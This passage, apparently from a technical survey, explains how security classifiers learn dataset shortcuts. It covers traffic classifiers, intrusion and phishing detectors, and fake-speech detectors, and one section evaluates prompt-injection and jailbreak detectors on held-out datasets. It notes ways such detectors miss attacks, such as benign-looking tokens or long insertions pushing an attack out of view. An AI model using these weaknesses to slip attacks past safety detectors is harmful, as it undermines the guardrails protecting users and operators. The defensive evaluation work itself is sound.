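Encryption hides the content of packets but leaves much of the headers readable. In the study of encrypted traffic described earlier, Zhao and colleagues traced the leakage to particular fields. They used ET-BERT, a language model adapted to network packets, to identify which of 120 websites a packet came from.

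A model can recognise a flow by its addresses and ports, by the running sequence and acknowledgement numbers in the TCP header, and by optional TCP timestamps, which have similar values throughout a session. The table shows how Zhao and colleagues changed these fields and how the changes affected ET-BERT's accuracy.

| Split and treatment of hidden identifiers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random, fields unchanged | 97.4% |
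| Packets split at random, fields randomised in the test set only | 19.5% |
| Packets split at random, fields removed in training and testing | 52.2% |
| Whole flows kept together, fields unchanged | 28.0% |

The drop to 19.5% shows how heavily the trained model depended on these fields. When trained without them, it reached 52.2%, still well above the score with whole flows kept together. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that other leaks remained. But they balanced the training classes in the whole-flow test by discarding data, which probably made that task somewhat harder.

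Pretraining contributed almost nothing to the high score. With random weights in place of its pretrained ones, ET-BERT still reached 97.1% after training on the randomly split packets. The result makes sense if the task was mostly matching packets to flows the model had already seen.

A simpler model, a random forest, used similar shortcuts. Without network addresses, it still classified 92.6% of randomly split packets correctly. Zhao and colleagues name the sequence and acknowledgement numbers as its most important features, although their chart appears to rank TCP window size and TTL higher. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise leaving out both numbers, as well as the packet identifier and checksum, which are also session-specific.

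These results are for identifying websites, and the results for detecting malware were different. On USTC-TFC, a dataset with ten ordinary applications and ten kinds of malware, all six pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues tested told malicious from benign packets at least 97.6% of the time. All the packets in a flow were kept together in either the training or the test set, so the models cannot have succeeded by recognising flows from training.

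Flows from the same computer can still land on both sides of a split that keeps each flow whole. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, put all flows started by the same computer on one side. The YaTC model's F1, averaged over the classes, fell from 99.1% to 75.2% on USTC-TFC and from 78.3% to 23.2% on a dataset of ordinary application traffic. Part of the drop may reflect real differences in how the computers used the same software, which a random split would also hide.

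In another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied how many source addresses the training and test sets shared. Sharing all of them instead of none raised ET-BERT's accuracy by about 32 points when the model could see addresses and ports, and by about 8 points when they were masked. Most of the gain therefore came from these identifiers, but something else about familiar sources also helped.

### Perturbing a trained detector

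Yan and colleagues found further shortcuts in CIC-DoH, a dataset of encrypted domain-name lookups, some of which carry hidden malicious traffic. Malicious flows often last more than 500 seconds, much longer than most benign flows. Traffic from one attack program usually has a TCP window size of 501, a value absent from most benign flows. The window size limits how much more data the other computer may send, and it normally fluctuates.

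The third shortcut is "frame.protocols", a field that packet-analysis software fills in. It contains "eth" for benign traffic and "sll" for malicious traffic. The value "sll" refers to a format that Linux recording software can use when it saves packets. It shows how someone captured the traffic and is unrelated to what the traffic does.

LUCID, an existing neural network for detecting attacks, uses the relative time of packets, the TCP window size and this protocol field. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, it had an F1 of 94.89% and a false positive rate of 0.53%. When they altered or removed the three features, F1 fell below 50% and the false positive rate rose above 1%. Yan and colleagues found these features by inspecting the data. Tools such as BiasSeeker and Trustee, described later, search datasets or trained models more systematically.

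A fall like this can happen because the model lost information it relied on or because the altered input is unlike its training data. To separate the two causes, Yu and colleagues set network addresses to zero, first only in the test data and then in both the training and test data.

| Model and dataset | Original F1 | Addresses zeroed in test only | Addresses zeroed in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
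| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| ET-BERT, website traffic | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |

YaTC and NetMamba recovered completely after retraining, so they could do well on this test without the addresses. ET-BERT recovered only partly, perhaps because nothing else could replace the information in the addresses, or because zeroed fields did not suit its pretraining. The LUCID result is good evidence that the trained detector would fail if those three features changed, but a version retrained without them might do much better.

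A classifier that regains its full accuracy after addresses are removed may still rely on shortcuts. YaTC scored 99.5% on USTC-TFC without any addresses, but 75.2% on the same dataset when the test flows came from computers that were not in the training data. It may have used other traits of the training computers in place of their addresses.

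## Which checks on the data can find shortcuts before training?

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by examining finished detectors or by happening to notice something odd in a dataset. Four checks make the search more systematic, and developers can run them all before training the detector. Some involve training a model, but only to look for shortcuts in the data.

### Ranking tokens and explaining the top ones

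The first check needs only the examples and their labels. An auditor ranks the tokens by how strongly each is associated with the label, then shows the highest-ranked ones to someone who knows both the attacks and how the developers collected the data. That person tries to explain why each token is more common in one class. "Click" is more common in phishing because phishers want people to follow links, and that explanation would also hold for other companies' mail. The only plausible explanation for "houston" is that much of the benign mail came from Enron.

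BiasSeeker, a semi-automated tool by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to encrypted network traffic. It uses the packet-analysis program tshark to extract the fields of every packet, then converts the values to numbers, so that a network address becomes a 32-bit integer and a website's name becomes an index. It drops some fields, ranks the rest by adjusted mutual information (AMI), and leaves a person to sort and test the top ones. For a field X and label Y,

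AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, H is entropy, and E[I] is the average mutual information over random shuffles of the labels. A field unrelated to the label scores about 0, and one whose values match the labels one to one scores 1.

The correction matters for fields with many rare values. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 5% of them attacks, a field with 2,000 values that each occur in five messages would appear to remove about 40% of the label's uncertainty even if its values were random. AMI gives such a field a score of about 0, and gives the token that identifies 450 of the 500 attacks a score of about 0.80.

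### Discarding low-entropy fields

A filter that drops low-entropy fields can remove a good marker of a rare class. Wang and colleagues apply such a filter before computing AMI, to avoid misleadingly high scores, but don't give a threshold. In the 10,000-message example, a cut-off of 0.5 bits would discard the token that removes about 80% of the label's uncertainty, because the token's entropy is only 0.27 bits. The same cut-off would keep a field filled by coin tosses, which has an entropy of 1 bit and no connection to the label.

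The filter does less damage when there are many classes of similar size, as in most of the tasks Wang and colleagues studied. With 20 equal classes, the label has 4.3 bits of entropy, and a field with 0.27 bits could remove at most 6% of it.

The filter also seems unnecessary. Mutual information can't exceed the field's entropy, so a nearly constant field gets a low AMI anyway unless the label is nearly constant too. Dropping only the fields that never vary would be safer.

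AMI has a different problem with fields that take many values. It can score them too low because it divides by the larger of the two entropies. Suppose 200 addresses each sent 50 of the 10,000 messages, and ten of those addresses sent all the attacks and nothing else. The address would determine every label, but its entropy is 7.6 bits, so its AMI would be only about 0.04. Dividing by the label's entropy instead, while still subtracting the chance amount, gives 1 for the address and 0.80 for the token, which is a more useful ranking for a detector with two classes.

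Filters can also hide shortcuts in text. Java and colleagues removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the") before ranking the remaining words. They ranked the words to choose which ones to insert into a dataset, but an auditor who copied the filtering step would miss the question mark, one of the tokens most strongly tied to the safe label in WildGuard's training data.

A ranked list also doesn't show how much of the dataset its tokens cover together. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) count the sentences that contain at least one "give-away" word, meaning a word that appears under one label at least a chosen percentage of the time. On security data, that threshold has to be well above the class's share of the dataset. It is also better to choose the words using one half of the data and count the examples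 that contain them in the other half, since many rare words occur in only one class by chance.

### Three categories of suspect field

BiasSeeker's users sort the top fields into three categories and test each category differently.

| Category | Examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, the website name sent when an encrypted connection opens | Expert judgement of whether the field identifies the machine or helped to set the label |
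| Relative artefacts | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, TCP timestamps | Compare the AMI of the raw value with that of a relative value, such as the change between packets |
| Task-agnostic fields | Time-to-live, TCP window size, checksums | Compare the field's distribution across datasets |

The second test works because raw sequence numbers start from a value specific to the session, while the differences between them reflect packet lengths. If AMI falls sharply when relative values replace raw ones, the raw field was mostly identifying the session or machine. Wang and colleagues found the largest falls in malware datasets, especially for timestamps, and the smallest in datasets of virtual private network (VPN) traffic.

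For the third test, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. They average it over the set of classes C:

KL_avg(X) = (1/|C|) Σ_y KL(P₁(X | y) ‖ P₂(X | y))

P₁ and P₂ are the field's distributions within class y in the two datasets. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost 2.5% to 5% of packets. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size, 0.53 for TCP flags and about 0.05 for packet length. Window size therefore depends heavily on the network, so a detector that relies on it may fail when the network changes.

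Wang and colleagues report testing BiasSeeker on 19 datasets, though they name only about 15. Addresses and ports ranked near the top for VPN, malware and application traffic. Malware datasets also had high scores for window size and for the receiving machine's hardware address, which is a trait of the network where the traffic was recorded.

They then trained two models on six of the datasets, with and without the suspect fields. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The paper says that removing the website name also consistently lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy in four of the 12 comparisons. The training and test flows came from the same datasets, so these results show which fields helped the models on those datasets, but not whether removing them would help on other data.

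### Predicting the label from part of the input

The second check trains a model on inputs that lack the evidence it is supposed to need. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
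4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The method became widely known through language inference, the task that SNLI tests. Poliak and colleagues extended it to ten datasets, training a model on only the second sentence of each pair, called the hypothesis. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the datasets. On one, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences.

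In security, the reduced input might be an email's headers without its body, a prompt with its words in random order, or a single field from network traffic. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, gave a random forest only the destination port, which indicates the service the traffic is for (port 80, for example, is for ordinary web traffic). They used equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so guessing would score 50%.

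| Dataset | Accuracy from destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CICIDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| NSL-KDD (service name in place of port) | 75.4% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

Scores were high where attackers scanned many ports while the simulated users kept to a few services, as in CIDDS-002, and low where both used the same services. In one part of ISCX-IDS2012, 32,034 of 32,183 attack flows went to port 80, which the simulated users also used, and accuracy was only 57.9%.

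A port with a high score can still be relevant to the threat, because some attacks have to target a particular service. For example, an attacker guessing passwords for SSH, a remote login system, has to contact the SSH port. The port alone identified that attack in ISCX-IDS2012 with 100% accuracy, which is possible only if benign users in the sample hardly ever logged in over SSH. On a real network, the same rule would also flag administrators who use SSH for their work.

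Other fields also predicted the label. The source address often did so perfectly, because each machine in a testbed is usually either an attacker or a victim throughout. Start and end times scored 70% on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets. Even the source port, which the sender's operating system picks, scored between 60% and over 90%. D'hooge and colleagues point out that Linux and Windows draw these ports from different ranges, so the port number can be a clue to which kind of machine sent the traffic.

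The choice of test set affects this check too. On NSL-KDD, the service name scored 75.4% on the test set supplied with the dataset, which included new attacks, but 90.0% on a random split. An auditor looking for shortcuts in a dataset should therefore also run the check on a random split.

### Testing every field in turn

Addresses and ports are obvious possible shortcuts. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) looked for less obvious ones by training a separate random forest on each feature for each type of attack and recording the best F1. For nine of the 12 attack types they could score in CICIDS2017, a single feature reached at least 0.96. High scores could also mean that intrusion detection is easy, so they ran the same test on 12 general anomaly-detection datasets, most of them from real-world sources. The best single-feature F1 on those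 datasets ranged from 0.49 to 0.98 and exceeded 0.95 on only one.

The test looks at one feature at a time, so it can find a strong predictor but can't show why the feature works. *Discovering non-metadata contaminant features in intrusion detection datasets* (2022) adds a check that trains a model on one feature and one type of attack, then tests it on all the other types. A flood of requests and a password-guessing attack have little in common, so a feature that separates both from benign traffic equally well may reflect the testbed rather than either attack. Several features in each of six datasets behaved this way.

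An even simpler version allows only one comparison per feature, such as "is the flow longer than two seconds?" D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, in *Castles Built on Sand*, applied it to 17 security datasets, after removing known shortcuts from some of them. They scored each rule on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five features each scored above 0.95 for password-guessing attacks in a collection of over nine million flows. On CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, no feature did better than guessing.

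Those two results don't show that the datasets are free of shortcuts, because a single comparison can't isolate a value in the middle of a range, such as the window size of 501 in CIC-DoH. A decision tree with several comparisons is a better choice for this check.

### Interpreting high and low scores

A high score means that the label can be predicted without the intended concept, provided the reduced input contains no evidence of that concept. As noted earlier, word counts don't fully meet this condition. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* addresses this problem in datasets of vulnerable code by also checking whether the full input contains the answer. Two security researchers examined functions labelled as vulnerable and confirmed 151 of them, but needed information from outside the function every time. A detector that sees only the function lacks this information, so even a high score on the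 full input suggests that it relies on artefacts.

The check doesn't identify which cue is responsible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) adds that success on part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that a model given the whole input uses it. That can only be tested on a trained model.

A low score is even weaker evidence. A classifier based on word counts did far worse than the best published detector on DiverseVul, but the researchers caution that this does not prove the dataset is free of shortcuts. Another model, or another part of the input, might have revealed one.

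### Naming the source

The third check tests whether you can tell from the data where each example came from, and whether knowing this would help predict the label. It requires a record of each example's source. The second part is easier to do first, because it takes only a table of how many examples of each class came from each source. Knowing the source helps only if the share of attacks differs between sources.

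The table also shows the limit on how much harm source traces can do. A token that depends only on the source can't carry more information about the label than the source itself. In the PhishSigma++ dataset, 83% of emails come from single-class sources. A model that recognised every source could label all of these correctly, and at least half of the rest by guessing each source's more common class, for an accuracy of at least 91%.

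The auditor then trains a classifier to predict the source instead of the label, and should do this separately for attacks and benign examples. A classifier trained on both may distinguish Nazario's phishing from Enron's office mail just by recognising phishing. If a classifier can distinguish several benign archives, it can't be relying on the difference between attacks and benign mail, so the features it uses are good candidates for the expert's list. A classifier discussed in the next section identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

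Most intrusion datasets come from a single testbed, so the auditor has to treat machines, days or recordings as the sources. Because the machines keep fixed roles, a table of machines against classes is often enough to expose the shortcut.

A classifier's inability to tell which source a sample came from is reassuring only if the sources differ. Flood and colleagues examined a study that treated one attack type in UNSW-NB15 as a separate "target" dataset and trained a network to hide the difference. The three most common combinations of packet counts in that attack type also made up 40% of two other types, and many of the flows seemed identical. A classifier might struggle to tell these groups apart because they contain much the same traffic, even if all of it carries traces of the same testbed.

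### Comparing a token across sources

The fourth check tests whether a token favours the same class in every source. It needs at least two sources that each supply both classes. Suppose source A supplies 800 attacks and 200 benign messages, and source B supplies 200 attacks and 800 benign messages. The table gives invented figures for the share of messages in each class that contain a token.

| Token | Source A: attacks / benign | Source B: attacks / benign | Pooled: attacks / benign |
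|---|---|---|---|
| "password" | 60% / 20% | 50% / 15% | 58% / 16% |
| "invoice" | 40% / 10% | 5% / 20% | 33% / 18% |
| A mail program's footer | 80% / 90% | 5% / 10% | 65% / 26% |

"Password" is about three times as common in attacks as in benign messages in both sources, so it is the best candidate for a real signal. "Invoice" is four times as common in attacks in source A but four times as common in benign messages in source B. Pooling the sources hides this reversal and makes the word look like a moderate sign of an attack.

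The footer is more misleading. Within each source it is slightly more common in benign messages, but in the pooled data it is two and a half times as common in attacks. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most messages from source A have the footer and most of the attacks come from source A.

Flood and colleagues found that the initial TCP window size identified a flooding attack called DoS Hulk almost perfectly in the CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 dataset. However, a random forest using that feature identified none of the DoS Hulk flows in CICIDS2017.

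The related KL divergence that Wang and colleagues use measures how much token frequencies differ between datasets. If a token appeared in 10% of messages in both classes in one dataset and 60% in both classes in another, the divergence would be large even though the token was useless for detection in both datasets. Comparing attacks with benign messages within each source shows directly whether the association between token and class holds.

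That comparison is impossible when each source contains only one class, but the auditor can still compare attacks from different sources. Nazario's own address should appear throughout his phishing archive and almost never in phishing from elsewhere. A token that occurs in only one of several attack sources may be a shortcut, but it could also belong to a tactic that only one source recorded. A token that occurs in several sources may still be a shortcut, because sources can share an artefact. For example, CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 have similar designs and flow features calculated by the same program.

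### The order of the checks, and what escapes them

A sensible first check is the table of sources against classes, which takes minutes and shows how much a trace of the source could reveal about the class. Ranking the tokens comes next, since it produces a list short enough for a person to read. Comparing the listed tokens across sources then helps separate likely artefacts from likely signals. Training models on single fields or partial inputs takes more work but can catch patterns that the ranking missed. The source-naming classifier can come last, because it may need as much computing as the detector and its results are easier to interpret with a list of suspect tokens.

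Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must share some information with the label, and should therefore appear near the top of the ranking. This is true only of fields that predict the label on their own, unlike the pair of header values described earlier. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built the same kind of pattern into SNLI by adding one code word to each sentence in a pair. A model could read off the label from the two code words together, but could only guess from either sentence alone.

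They also found a natural example. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera" and the second sentence mentioned crying, the label was usually contradiction, apparently because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

An auditor can test every pair of fields in a typical intrusion dataset, since 80 fields make only 3,160 pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words makes about 1.25 billion pairs, many of which would look predictive by chance.

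Single-token counts also miss shortcuts based on style or position. Formal writing may not depend on any particular word, and the chatbots that learned to ignore the second of two questions were reacting to the text's position rather than its content. An auditor can build a partial-input test for such a pattern, for example by giving a model only each message's length and punctuation, but has to suspect the pattern first.

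## Which tests on a trained model can find shortcuts before deployment?

Checks on the data can't show which cues a particular model uses, so developers also have to test the trained model. The simplest test is to run the model on data from a source that wasn't used in training.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests prompt-attack detectors this way. It pools about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are attacks. The attacks range from plain requests for harmful content to instructions hidden in emails, and the benign prompts include 10,000 Enron emails. Each detector is a logistic regression classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt.

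Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, with leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO). LODO trains a detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The score is AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign prompt, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Published gap (points) |
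|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be 16.9 points, based on its two AUCs. The LODO scores for Gemma and Qwen may also be slightly optimistic, because Fomin used LODO results to choose which layer of each model to read.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allowed a separate comparison for each. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama-based detector.

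| Dataset | Share of attacks | Same-source test | Left out of training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could be chance. The other gaps are too large to be chance, except SafeGuard's, which is small.

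With Enron left out of the training data, the detector flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless emails, compared with 0.8% in the same-source test. A likely reason is that most of the remaining training emails were attacks, which made the layout of an email a good sign of an attack. LLMail, another of the datasets, consists of nearly 10,000 emails that all contain injections, and BIPIA, part of which is emails, is 95% attacks.

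Accuracy can also drop because the left-out dataset contains a kind of attack that the others lack. Mosscap consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and after Fomin merged it with a small dataset of the same kind, nothing else in the collection resembled it. A detector that misses a fifth of these attempts may not have learned about passwords. But the type of attack doesn't explain every drop. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, and each was in the training data when the other was left out, yet the Llama-based detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. When Fomin left out both together, average recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so even LODO can overestimate how well a detector will catch entirely new attacks.

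Part of the AUC gap may come from detectors scoring on different scales, rather than from failing to tell attacks from benign prompts within a dataset. LODO produces a different detector for each left-out dataset, and the overall AUC compares scores across all of them. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Differing scales are still a problem in practice, because a company has to set its threshold before the new prompts arrive.

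AUC also averages over false positive rates that no security team would accept. When Fomin set the threshold to flag 0.4% of benign prompts, the Llama-based detector caught 20.4% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules) and 11.5% of the password attempts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 100% of the password attempts at the same false positive rate. A LODO report should therefore include recall at the false positive rate planned for deployment.

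Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing works only if nothing closely related to the left-out dataset remains in training. Pajola and colleagues' phishing experiment broke this condition because it included two versions of the Enron dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All the duplicated prompts were benign, so the LODO results for benign datasets are probably a little too good.

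LODO also requires retraining the detector once for each dataset. Each round takes minutes with logistic regression, but could take too long to be practical with a large fine-tuned model. A company that buys a finished detector can't retrain it, so it has to test the detector on data that the vendor could not have used.

### Which features depend on one dataset?

LODO can show that a detector does badly on new data, but not which features are responsible. Fomin looked for them by measuring how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was left out. Single activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin first passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play.

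Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a detector trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio between the two:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

The next table works this out for three invented features and three datasets, A, B and C.

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
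| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Email layout | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| Program code | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.40 |

Role-play keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is missing. Email layout gets most of its weight from dataset B. Program code counts as evidence of an attack when dataset C is present, and as evidence against an attack when it is missing.

Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest weights and called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Fourteen of the 50 (28%) were shortcuts in the Llama-based detector and 22 (44%) in the Gemma-based one. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also rises to 43% if the top 200 features are included. Fomin gives no independent reason to prefer 0.5, so the 28% is better for comparing detectors than for estimating how much of a detector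 is a shortcut.

Three datasets that contain only attacks accounted for 11 of Llama's 14 shortcuts. Six of the 14 were at least 1.5 times as common in attacks as in benign prompts, so an auditor who compared only frequencies between the classes would probably have accepted them.

Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, which isn't always a fault. A feature that recognises requests for passwords would lose much of its weight without Mosscap because the other datasets have few such requests. Two features that nearly duplicate each other can also trade weight when the data changes, which gives one of them a low score that doesn't indicate a shortcut. Retention can also miss a shortcut. If several attack datasets share the same artefact, leaving out any one of them hardly changes the artefact's weight, so its retention stays near 1.

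Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Some of this accuracy must come from real differences in content, since a password request doesn't look like an Enron email. But when datasets are this easy to tell apart, a detector could recognize the ones that contain only one class and label their prompts by source.

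Removing all 14 flagged features from the Llama-based detector changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the drop in LODO performance. The AUC is described as the overall figure in the paper's main text, but as the average over the datasets with both classes in its appendix, where it went from 0.867 to 0.866. In either case, other features made up for the loss, which is plausible because the autoencoder supplies 131,072 features and many of them carry traces of the datasets. Several broader attempts to remove such traces did not close the gap either.

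### Changing one token at a time

Paired inputs test a suspect token more directly. The tester makes a copy of a message, changing only that token, and compares the detector's verdicts on the two versions. Any difference in the verdicts must come from that change.

*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) applies the idea to detectors of fake speech. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to their output, while human recordings have none, so a detector trained on both can learn that a watermark means a fake. Adding the watermark to real voices raised one detector's equal error rate from 16% to 75%. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real voices, and guessing gives 50%. Removing the watermark from a fake let it escape detection.

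In text, inserting any extra word might change a verdict, so the tester also needs a control. Suppose a company suspects that its phishing filter treats "enron" as a sign of legitimate mail. It takes 1,000 phishing emails and makes two copies of each, one with "enron" added to the signature and one with the name of a company that never appears in the training data. These are invented results:

| Version | Phishing emails caught |
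|---|---|
| Unchanged | 940 |
| Unfamiliar company name added | 936 |
| "enron" added | 871 |

The control name cost the filter 4 emails and "enron" cost it 69, so about 65 of the extra misses are due to "enron" in particular. To check that this isn't chance, the tester looks only at emails on which the two altered copies got different verdicts. Say the filter missed 70 emails only in the "enron" version (b) and 5 only in the control version (c). If the two names had the same effect, b and c would be about equal, and McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

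z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 65 / √75 ≈ 7.5

A value this high rules out chance.

A test like this can go wrong in several ways, most of them avoidable:

- The change must not alter the correct label. Adding a company name doesn't make a phishing email honest, but deleting its link might. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should read a sample of the altered messages.
- The control should match the token in length, position and type. It is safer to use several controls, because any one word may have an association of its own.
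- Both classes need testing. Adding a benign-looking token to attacks reveals missed attacks, and adding an attack-like token to benign messages reveals false alarms.
- Swapping is usually better than deleting, which can leave a broken sentence or an impossible packet. In network traffic, the replacement should be a value that real traffic contains, and fields calculated from it, such as checksums, need updating.
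- Many detectors read only a limited number of tokens, so a long insertion at the start of a message can push the attack out of view.
- The tester should choose the messages before seeing any verdicts, and take them from several sources.

Recording scores as well as verdicts also helps, because a token can shift a confident detector's score a long way without moving it across the threshold. If changing one token has no effect, the next step is to change its whole group, such as every header line that an archive adds, because Fomin's result with the 14 features suggests that a detector can have many substitutes for any one trace.

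The trigger-word tests on prompt-attack detectors covered earlier follow parts of this design. Feng and colleagues' test of refusal wording, which uses neutral control sentences, follows most of it.

### Telling a shortcut from a change in conditions

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary changes in recording conditions. Real and fake recordings in a common benchmark contain different amounts of silence, which a detector of fake speech can exploit. The researchers added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings without changing the speech.

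The researchers compared several detectors, including one trained on recordings with randomly trimmed silences and one trained without them. The table shows how each detector's cost changed when the researchers put noise before the fake recordings. Cost is a weighted sum of missed fakes and rejected real voices, and the final costs were calculated from the published increases.

| Detector | Cost before | Increase | Cost after |
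|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without trimming | 0.004 | 66-fold | about 0.27 |
| Trained with trimming | 0.203 | 42% | about 0.29 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first detector relied on silence and the second did not. This seems right, because the first detector's cost rose by 0.26 and the second's by only 0.09. But the 66-fold increase in the first detector's cost is mostly a result of dividing by a number close to zero, and the two detectors performed about equally badly after the change. Ratios are also misleading in their comparison with a second benchmark, where the first detector's cost rose by only 67%, but from 0.302, which is still an increase of 0.20. Comparisons of detectors should report the change in missed attacks or false alarms as well as the ratio.

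For contrast, they tested the detectors on recordings that had passed through telephone and internet-call systems. The compression raised the two detectors' costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. They treat a similar drop in performance across all models as a sign of changed conditions, and a drop that depends on how a model was trained as a sign of a shortcut. This rule of thumb is useful, but it needs at least two models and fails if they all learned the same shortcut.

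Some changes also destroy real evidence. When the researchers filtered out low frequencies from both real and fake recordings, every detector got much worse, and they attribute this to the loss of traces that speech generators leave. Similarly, if deleting every verb from emails made a filter worse, that wouldn't show that the filter relied on verbs as a shortcut.

### Reading an explanation of the model

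Paired inputs work only if the tester already suspects a particular shortcut. Explanation methods can suggest where to look by describing what a model relies on overall or in a single decision.

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that describes a whole model. Trustee uses the model's training data to train a small decision tree that copies the model's decisions instead of predicting the true labels. It repeats this to get several candidate trees and keeps the one that agrees most often with the others, so the result depends less on any one sample. A network expert can then read the tree. If the first split tests whether a packet's time-to-live is 126, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

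The tree is useful only if it copies the model well. Jacobs and colleagues measure this as fidelity, the F1 score of the tree's decisions when the model's decisions are treated as correct. They also want the tree to be small enough to read, which can conflict with fidelity.

Members of the same team later used Trustee on nine models from eight published papers. All nine had F1 scores close to 1, but in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report that they could not trust any of them to work in new settings. The models include ET-BERT, YaTC and Kitsune, all discussed earlier. In each case, the team traced the problem to how other researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data.

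The team judged all nine models untrustworthy, but some may not have learned shortcuts, because failing on inputs unlike the training data also counted. They found the papers through an informal survey, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

A tree can also miss a shortcut that the model uses. A tree that copies 99% of a model's decisions can leave out a rule that matters in the other 1%, which might be the messages from one small archive. And if two fields always agree in the training data, such as an attacker's address and its time-to-live, the tree may use one while the model uses the other. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that finding no shortcut does not make a model trustworthy.

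### Do highlighted words point to the shortcut?

Explanations of a text classifier's verdict usually highlight words, with darker shading for those that mattered more. Different methods can highlight very different words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review containing the name "Eastwood". One method ranked the name as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and a fourth put it in between. A developer checking whether the model had learned to rely on actors' names would get no clear answer.

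Bastings and colleagues planted their own shortcuts to find out which methods to trust. They added invented tokens to copies of some training examples and set the labels according to those tokens, which made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on a token appearing with a second one, or on the order of two tokens.

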